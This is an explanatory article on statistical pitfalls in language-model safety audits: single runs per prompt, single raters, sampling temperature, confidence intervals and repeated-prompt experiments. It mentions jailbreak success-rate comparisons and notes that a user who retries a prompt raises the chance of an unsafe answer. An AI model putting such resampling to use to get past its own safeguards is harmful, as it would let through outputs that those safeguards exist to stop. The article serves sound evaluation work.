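# Single-run testing and single-auditor observation as sources of error in model safety evaluations

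## What a safety audit observes and what it concludes

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A safety audit tests whether the model gives dangerous or abusive answers. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts, sorts the responses into safe and unsafe, and reports a result. Developers, outside researchers and government institutes all run audits before a model's release. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deployment, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence.

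Many auditors send each prompt only once, rely on one person or one automated judge for the labels, and test only in English. These shortcuts save time and money. Whether they weaken the audit depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. It takes very little evidence to show that a model can give an unsafe answer and much more to estimate how often it does, and no amount of testing can show that it never will.

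### A small audit, from prompt to verdict

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's chat model helps people commit fraud or harm themselves. The auditor writes 100 harmful requests in English. A program sends each request to the model once and saves the response. A colleague reads all 100 responses and marks three of them unsafe, and the auditor reports that the model is "3% unsafe".

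This invented audit has the same parts as a real one. The auditor is the person, team or AI agent that chooses the prompts, runs the test and draws the conclusion. The colleague is a rater, who labels responses as safe or unsafe. The program is the harness, and a run is one response it collects from one prompt under stated settings. The auditor and rater can be the same person, but the roles fail in different ways. A second rater would catch a wrong label, but a second auditor would be needed to find out whether other prompts or settings would have changed the verdict.

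At every stage the auditor made a choice that somebody else could reasonably have made differently.

| Stage | Choice in the example | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100 direct requests | The same requests reworded, or placed inside a story |
| Language | English | Several languages |
| Sampling settings | The provider's defaults | Temperature 0, or a fixed seed |
| Response | One run per prompt | Ten runs per prompt |
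| Label | One rater | Three raters and a majority vote, or an automated judge |
| Aggregation | Share of responses that are unsafe | Share of prompts with at least one unsafe response |

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the full set of such decisions the evaluation protocol and asks evaluators to document them. The guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but a safety auditor faces the same decisions.

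At each step in generating a response, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. A sampling setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after a harmful request the model assigns 95% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and 5% to "Sure". At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change. At temperature 2 the chance of "Sure" rises to about 19%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 0.3%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the response begins with "I".

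The draw depends on a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software makes the same draws, but the probabilities can shift slightly between identical requests. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that the same input may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is chosen.

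An auditor who runs an open model on their own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes the calculation independent of the batch and accepts a seed for each request, so that a response is repeatable even above temperature 0. The software slowed the system by about 34% on average. Auditors who reach a model through a company's servers have less control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In either case, auditors can still use repeated sampling, collecting several runs of the same prompt under the same settings. A fixed seed doesn't replace repeated sampling, because it lets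 someone else reproduce only one response and ordinary users get other draws.

Labelling also takes judgement. Counting refusals, in which the model declines the request, as safe and everything else as unsafe is too simple. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) labelled 3,000 responses to harmful prompts. Some safe responses were bare refusals, while others explained the danger or offered the user support. A few responses only repeated the prompt. A rater needs a rule for such cases, and so does a judge, the language model or classifier that labels responses in place of a person.

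The reported rate of unsafe behavior can depend on how an audit aggregates its results, even when the label on every response stays the same. Suppose an auditor runs each of 100 prompts ten times and finds 30 unsafe responses among the 1,000. The share of unsafe responses is 3%. But if those 30 came from 30 different prompts, then 30% of prompts produced at least one unsafe response. If they all came from three prompts, both figures are 3%.

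### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Suppose an auditor finds that three of a model's 100 responses are unsafe. All three concern self-harm, and every response about fraud is safe. The auditor might conclude that the model can fail, that it fails 3% of the time, that it fails more often than a competitor's model, or that it does not fail on fraud.

One unsafe response proves that the model can fail. The saved text is the evidence and anyone may read it, so the conclusion holds even if the auditor tested in only one language or sent each prompt once. The main risk is that the auditor wrongly labeled a response unsafe, but if the audit flagged only three responses, a second reader can check them in minutes. Much red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, aims only to show that a model can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires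 valid measurement*, describe such red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of how people use failure rates.

An auditor who reports a harm rate has to specify what it is a rate of. As Kaur points out, the rate depends on the model, how the tester elicits the harm, the scoring rule, the threat the test is meant to represent and the sampling protocol. The 3% could describe these 100 prompts or harmful requests in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for accuracy scores in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They separate performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. More runs of the same 100 prompts give a more precise estimate of the rate on those prompts. Estimating the wider rate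 also requires enough prompts, chosen to represent the requests the auditor cares about, and the estimate has a larger margin of error (a wider confidence interval). Neither rate gives the failure probability of a single prompt, which is the chance that one run of it produces an unsafe response. The auditor has to run that prompt repeatedly to estimate it.

Suppose the competitor's model gave five unsafe responses to the same 100 prompts, compared with three from the first model. In the terms Chouldechova and colleagues use, the statement that the competitor's model gave more unsafe responses on this test is descriptive. The claim that it fails more often is inferential, because it goes beyond these responses. The claim that it is less safe is evaluative, because it also assumes that the failure rate captures what people mean by safety. The comparison holds only if both rates estimate comparable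 quantities and the test measures them accurately for both models.

Published comparisons do not always give each method the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one. For the second, they had scored a single response to each prompt. A prompt that produces an unsafe response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the reported rates are weak evidence of which jailbreak works better.

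Even a fair comparison of two models needs a lot of data. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the report by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. Kaur adds that detecting a difference between two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Three failures against five in an audit of 100 prompts is therefore very weak evidence for ranking two models.

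No number of safe responses can prove that the model does not fail on requests about fraud. The next run might be unsafe, and so might the response to a request that the auditor never thought of. A clean result can support an upper limit on the failure rate, under assumptions about how the auditor chose the prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes the assumption behind the stronger conclusion, that the model does not fail, as the belief that no failures in three or fewer samples implies robust behaviour under repeated use.

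In 2023, Vidgen and colleagues published SimpleSafetyTests, a suite of 100 English prompts, 20 in each of five areas of harm. They used it to test 15 models, with one response per prompt in each of two conditions. Llama 2 (13B) and Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses, but Vidgen and colleagues wrote that such a score "only indicates that no safety risks have been found". They offered the suite as a first check, which is a reasonable use because a model that fails on blunt requests for bomb-making instructions has a problem whatever its failure rate elsewhere.

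The two test conditions also show how much a score depends on the settings as well as the model. In one, the researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's request, that told the model to be careful. The share of unsafe responses fell from 25% to 16% across all models, and from 50% to 15% for Wizard-Mega.

### Random error, bias and missing coverage

If the auditor repeated the whole example, the count might be one or six. More data can reduce this random error, but it has to be the right kind: extra runs for random variation in the model's responses, and extra prompts for variation in which requests the auditor happened to write.

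Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias that comes from labelling errors. Let α be the true share of unsafe responses, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The rate the auditor should expect to report is then

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

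Suppose 1% of the responses are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of those and 3% of the safe ones. The expected reported rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Increasing the sample to 100,000 responses would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias, because the expected rate does not depend on the number of responses.

Judge errors can also make two equally unsafe models appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's responses are truly unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. The judge is therefore expected to label 46% of one model's responses unsafe and 60% of the other's.

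Prompts can also introduce bias. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier study that had reported high failure rates in that category. They found one prompt that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous even though only one answer clearly broke the policy.

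Missing coverage is a different problem, because the auditor has no data on the requests in question. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark request for racial slurs but did not consistently refuse variations of it. Repeating the original wording a thousand times would not have revealed this. Repetition also cannot show how a model responds in a language the auditor left out. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

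Using more raters can turn some biases into random error. If a single rater is unusually strict, that strictness biases the audit however many responses the rater reads. With several raters from the same pool, individual strictness starts to average out, and the auditor can at least see how much the raters differ.

### Measuring agreement between raters

When unsafe responses are rare, the percentage of responses that two raters label the same way overstates how well they agree on which ones are unsafe. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 responses and flag 20 as unsafe, but have only 10 flagged responses in common. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither flagged, so their agreement rate is 98%, even though each rater labeled as safe half of the responses the other flagged.

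Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each flagged 2% of responses at random, they would both flag a given response 0.04% of the time and both pass it 96.04% of the time, so they would agree by chance 96.08% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If raters with these flag rates agree on 98% of responses, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

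How much disagreement between the raters harms an audit depends on what the audit claims. Both raters would report a failure rate of 2%, so the overall result would not change. But they would disagree on ten of the twenty failures listed by at least one of them, which matters a great deal to a developer who wants to fix them.

Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. If each rater had flagged 200 responses and they had still disagreed on only 20, raw agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be about 0.94. An auditor should therefore report the counts along with the coefficient. For SimpleSafetyTests, Vidgen and colleagues asked three trained raters to apply written guidelines and set aside their own beliefs about what is unsafe. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, and a version of kappa for more than two raters came to 0.83. These results show that three people could apply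 one set of rules consistently, but raters using different rules might have judged some responses differently.

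## What one response per prompt can show, according to probability theory

Even if the raters label every response correctly, an auditor who sends each prompt once sees only one of the many responses the model could have given. The simplest way to quantify the uncertainty this leaves is to treat each run as a weighted coin toss that comes up unsafe with probability p. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* takes this approach, with a separate p for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and assumes that runs are independent. That assumption is reasonable when each run starts a new conversation, because the model carries nothing over between conversations, but it is wrong when a fixed seed makes every run a copy of the first.

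### How often an auditor misses a failure

If a prompt has a failure probability p of 5%, a single run gives a safe response 95% of the time. The chance that k independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)^k, which is 86% for three runs and 60% for ten. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response, an auditor needs 0.95^k to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4).

| Failure probability | Chance that 1 run misses it | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
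|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 2,995 |

A handful of runs is enough to catch a failure that occurs half the time, but when the failure rate is below about 5%, three runs are barely better than one.

### Intervals for a few failures and for none

The same arithmetic applies to an audit of many prompts if the auditor draws them at random from a large pool and sends each one once. The probability p is then the average failure probability over the pool. In the invented audit from the previous section, three of 100 responses were unsafe. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), or 3% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. Its lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

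Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages in large samples. With zero failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the auditor were certain. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates, and at 100 questions the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For three failures in 100, it runs from about 1% to 8.5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact but more conservative, runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. An auditor who reports "3%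 unsafe" therefore can't rule out a true rate nearly three times as high.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to the user's state, human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases with Claude, and the exact confidence interval for the failure rate was 0.69% to 9.43%. Differences between small counts are just as uncertain. The same raters found six failures in 72 cases under one experimental condition and one in 72 under the unmodified condition. A standard significance test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.116, so chance could easily explain it.

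For zero failures there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If n runs produced no failure, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, and from the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 100 safe responses, the limit is 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressing surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to statistical work from 1934 and 1983. The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided exact interval for zero unsafe responses in 100 goes up to 3.6%.

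Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result there puts the harm rate below 0.57%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift an auditor's belief. Zero failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it tells the auditor almost nothing about which of those two rates is correct. A clean single-run audit can therefore be good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones.

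A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool drug trials, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero events. If a judge catches only half of the unsafe responses, an upper limit of 3% on the rate of flagged responses means an upper limit of 6% on the rate of unsafe ones.

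### A hundred runs of one prompt and one run of a hundred prompts

An auditor can get zero failures in 100 runs by running one prompt 100 times or 100 prompts once each. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% in both cases. In the first case, the limit applies only to the failure probability of that one prompt, while in the second it applies to the average failure probability over the pool from which the auditor drew the prompts.

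If the auditor wrote the prompts by hand instead of drawing them at random, the 3% limit still holds for the average p over those 100 prompts, but it does not extend to harmful requests in general. The chance of a clean result is the product of all the (1 − p) terms, and for a given average p that product is largest when every prompt has the same p. Differences in p between prompts therefore make a clean result less likely, so the limit is conservative.

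A low average failure rate can still hide a high failure rate on individual prompts. One safe run of a prompt rules out, at the 95% confidence level, only failure probabilities above 95%. If three of the 100 prompts each failed 60% of the time and the rest never failed, the audit would still find no failures about 6% of the time.

The zero results that developers publish come from a mix of these designs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' own documents. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These three counts can't go into the same formula as if they were all counts of independent trials. Some reports gave 0%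 without a denominator or a rounding rule, so a reader can't tell whether the count was actually zero.

### Two models with the same average

An auditor tests two hypothetical models on the same 100 prompts. Model A always fails on five of them and never on the other 95. Model B fails 5% of the time on every prompt. Both have an average failure rate of 5%.

With one run per prompt, model A gives five unsafe responses and model B gives about five, usually between three and seven. An auditor who sees five failures can't tell from the data which kind of model produced them. If the auditor draws the prompts at random from a large pool with the same pattern, the two cases become exactly alike, because each response from either model then has a 5% chance of being unsafe.

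Repeating the test quickly distinguishes the two models. Model A fails on the same five prompts again. The chance that all five of model B's failures recur on a second run is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. With further runs, the number of prompts that have failed at least once grows for model B but stays at five for model A.

| Tries per prompt | Model A: prompts with at least one failure | Model B: prompts with at least one failure, on average |
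|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

The two models need different fixes. Model A fails on five particular prompts, and its developer can find them by running each prompt once. Model B has a small chance of failing on any prompt, so fixing only the five that happened to fail would leave it almost unchanged.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, found that averages hid differences between prompts in real evaluation data. A judge compared answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 prompts. In a single run, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini on 41 of them, which looks like a tie. Fifty runs per prompt showed that the judge would prefer GPT-4o mini more than three-quarters of the time on 23 prompts and would prefer GPT-4.1 nano that often on about 20 others.

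Some newer benchmarks report both kinds of figure. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act unsafely when evidence is missing, gives both the share of its 300 tasks on which a model ever failed and the average share of attempts that failed. As with the two jailbreaks in the previous section, the "ever failed" figures are based on unequal numbers of attempts. GPT-6-Luna completed 3,060 of the relevant test conditions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 1,951.

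### Splitting the error between prompts and runs

A formula shows how much extra runs help and where they stop helping. Suppose the auditor draws n prompts at random and runs each one K times. Prompt i has failure probability p_i, and its score is the share of its K runs that were unsafe. The score can vary for two reasons: the auditor might have drawn a different prompt, and the model might have responded differently to the same prompt. A single run of prompt i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent runs divides that by K. The law of total variance adds the two sources together:

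variance of one prompt's score = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / K

Var(p_i) is the variance between prompts, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the average variance within prompts. The audit's overall rate is the average of n independent scores, so its error variance is

(variance between prompts) / n + (variance within prompts) / (nK)

More prompts shrink both terms. More runs shrink only the second.

For labels that are either safe or unsafe, the two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average failure probability. When K = 1, the error variance is therefore m(1 − m)/n however the total is split between the two, which is why one run per prompt can't tell model A from model B. The next table adds a model C, which fails half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, so its average is also 5%. The table gives each model's standard error (the square root of the error variance), assuming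 the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger pool.

| Model | Variance between prompts | Variance within prompts | Standard error, 1 run each | Standard error, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| B | 0 | 0.0475 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.025 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

The derivation follows Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide written at Anthropic. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Using two runs per question instead of one cuts the error variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but even an unlimited number can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises raising the number of runs per question, K, only until the within-question variance divided by K is small compared with the variance between questions.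 *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) divides the variance into the same two parts for a safety test with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt from each model.

In practice, the within-prompt share of variance depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of ten creativity prompts from 12 models. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% to 34% of the variance, depending on the measure. Creative prompts allow many different answers, so these shares don't carry over to refusals. The experiments that repeat harmful prompts are a better guide.

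An auditor who runs each prompt only once can't estimate how much of the variation in results comes from randomness between runs and how much comes from the prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording a question changes a model's score, used one run for each wording. Its estimate of the wording effect therefore includes any random variation between runs, and the paper treats that estimate as an upper limit.

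Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid a second run, unless the auditor wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. The setting should remove most of the variation within prompts, but it can also change the average score. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly from one-third to 1, its average accuracy is two-thirds. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so its accuracy rises to three-quarters and the variance between questions grows about fivefold. The distortion could be worse in a safety audit. If model B's failures all came from the 5% chance of "Sure" in the earlier example, an audit at temperature 0 would find none of them, while users at the default setting would still get unsafe responses.

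### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten prompts

Miller warns that the formula for the margin of error gives a wrong answer when n counts every response, because several responses to one prompt are not independent draws from the population of prompts. Suppose an auditor runs 100 prompts ten times each and pools the labels, setting n = 1,000. With model A, all ten runs of a prompt agree and amount to a single observation. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 2.2, so the interval is about a third as wide as it should be. Pooling causes no error with model B, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of model is under test.

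The remedy is to average the labels for each prompt first and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. The same problem arises when different prompts are closely related. Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic models was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, the ratio was 1.9.

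### The case for one run per prompt

The variance formula also provides the best argument for single runs. Suppose the auditor can make N runs in total and has unlimited suitable prompts. If they use n prompts with K runs each, then nK = N, and the within-prompt term is (variance within prompts)/N however they divide the runs. Only the between-prompt term depends on the division, and it is smallest when n is as large as possible, so the most precise estimate of the average rate comes from running N different prompts once each.

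For model C and a budget of 1,000 runs, the difference is large.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |

Spreading runs across prompts also gives a better chance of finding a first failure. Ten runs on ten randomly chosen prompts have a 40% chance of producing at least one unsafe response from model C. Ten runs of one randomly chosen prompt have about a 10% chance, because 90% of the prompts never produce an unsafe response.

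So sending each of several thousand varied prompts once is a sound choice for an auditor who reports only the average rate. This assumes that adding a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one, and that the result is a plain average. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studies a more complicated estimate, for which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats. With a fixed budget, it can then be better to use fewer items and repeat each several times.

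### Where the defence of single runs fails

Many auditors have a limited set of prompts, such as a published benchmark or a set that experts spent months writing. Once they have run each prompt once, they can get more data from that set only by repeating prompts. If the auditor wants the rate on those prompts alone, the between-prompt term drops out and the error variance is (variance within prompts)/(nK). Ten runs per prompt then cut the standard error to about a third of its single-run value. NIST likewise notes that more trials per item can make an estimate more precise, including an estimate for the wider population of questions.

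Repeated runs are especially useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question cancels much of the variation between questions, but not the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation for many pairs of models and found that the variation between runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect it. Comparing question by question lowered that to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they don't show how large the gain would be in safety audits. Miller's formula for planning a comparison also shows a benefit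 from repeated runs. In an example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

An auditor can repeat some prompts more than others. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a short pilot, after which each question gets further runs in proportion to how much its results varied. In safety testing, this would probably miss a failure probability of 2%, because a prompt whose pilot runs were all safe shows no variation and gets no further runs. Kher and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a probability distribution for each prompt's failure rate, which stays wide until there are enough runs to narrow it. They then run whichever prompt is expected to reduce uncertainty most.

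A claim about a particular prompt needs repeated runs even when a test includes many prompts. As Kher and colleagues point out, one response can't distinguish a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time from one that it refuses 99% of the time, because a refusal is the more likely outcome for both. They ran GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test of model safeguards. From repeated runs, they estimated a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one of those prompts less than 2% of the time. A single run would have shown only that some prompt had failed, not whether the failure was a one-off, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

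Rare failures are a problem for any small test. If every request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an unsafe response, an audit of 100 single runs has a 1% chance of finding one. Over 100,000 requests from users, at least one failure is almost certain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure over n queries as

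1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

where each p is the failure probability of one query. The sum of many small probabilities matters here, and so do the few queries with unusually large ones.

Spreading single runs over more prompts is still the best way to find a failure, but when all the responses are safe, the auditor learns nothing about how close each prompt came to failing. A hundred refusals look identical even if some of the prompts fail once in 50 tries and others once in a million. Jones and colleagues estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful output, mostly from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens and in some tests by repeated sampling. To forecast the risk across a much larger number of queries, they took the ten riskiest queries in the test set, fitted a line to how quickly risk rises toward the extreme end, and extended the line. In tests on requests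 for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast for the single riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the auditor did.

An auditor's average rate describes users who ask once and accept the answer, but a person who wants instructions for a crime can ask again. With model B, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one unsafe response in 20 tries. With model A, retrying doesn't help, because five prompts produce an unsafe response on the first try and the others never do. To estimate how many prompts would produce an unsafe response for someone willing to try 20 times, the auditor has to run each prompt repeatedly or assume a pattern of failure that they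 can't check with single runs.

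## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

How much a single run misses depends on how often a model's answers to the same prompt vary. This has to be measured, and researchers have done so by sending the same harmful prompts to a model many times. Much of this work uses small open models, which researchers can run on their own machines with full control of the settings.

### How often the safety label changes

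In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. Larsen revised the paper in October 2026 to add reliability figures for each temperature.

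Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as the judge, labeled each response as a refusal, full compliance or a partial answer, which gave limited information with warnings. Larsen counted a flip when a prompt's 20 responses did not all get the same label. Larsen also calculated a stability index, the share of a prompt's responses that got the most common label. One request for copyrighted text produced 11 partial answers, seven fully compliant ones and two refusals, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55.

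| Model | Prompts with a flip in 20 runs | Mean stability index | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

On average, about a quarter of prompts flipped. A stable model is not necessarily safe. Gemma was the most stable of the four models and refused least often, and a model that complied with every request would have a perfect stability index of 1.

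When Larsen compared only the five runs at the same temperature, the average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20-run rates in the table, because a label has more chances to change over more runs.

Larsen repeated the analysis with two labels instead of three. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. So on roughly one prompt in nine, a model complied fully in some runs and not in others. On more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model gave only refusals and partial answers.

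The least stable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, with an index below 0.5, were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics and book passages. An audit of prompts about fraud and self-harm might therefore find fewer flips than Larsen did. Prompts with words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable, but the correlation was only 0.18, too weak for an auditor to predict which prompts need repeating.

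Some of the flips may come from the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label as Claude on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses from two of the models, with a kappa of 0.62. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error, because the filter also removes borderline responses that really did vary.

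### Whether three runs are enough

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. This advice is based on an analysis of only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. For each prompt, Larsen treated the majority label across all runs as correct, then checked whether the majority label of a smaller random sample of those runs matched it.

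| Runs drawn | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Most of this agreement comes from prompts that always got the same label, since any run of those matches the majority. With this judge, 32% of Llama's prompts changed label at least once in 20 runs. These prompts account for all of the disagreement, so a single run gave the minority label on roughly a quarter of them.

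A majority vote is also the wrong reference for an auditor looking for failures. Suppose a prompt produces an unsafe response 10% of the time. The majority label is "safe", and a majority vote over three runs gives that label 97% of the time. But three runs have only a 27% chance of including an unsafe response, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Even if one of the three responses is unsafe, the majority label is still "safe", although the auditor has seen a failure. To show that a model can fail, the auditor should keep every unsafe response, whatever the majority label.

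The agreement figures are also too high because Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same runs that set the majority. If a prompt gets one of two labels with equal probability, a new run would match the majority of five earlier runs half the time. A run picked from among those five would match it 69% of the time, because that run helped to decide the majority. The majority of three runs picked from the five would match it 81% of the time.

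Drawing all five runs gives 100% agreement by construction, as Larsen points out, so that figure does not show that five runs are enough. Larsen still advises using all five seeds at temperatures 0.7 and 1, where three seeds fall short of 97% agreement.

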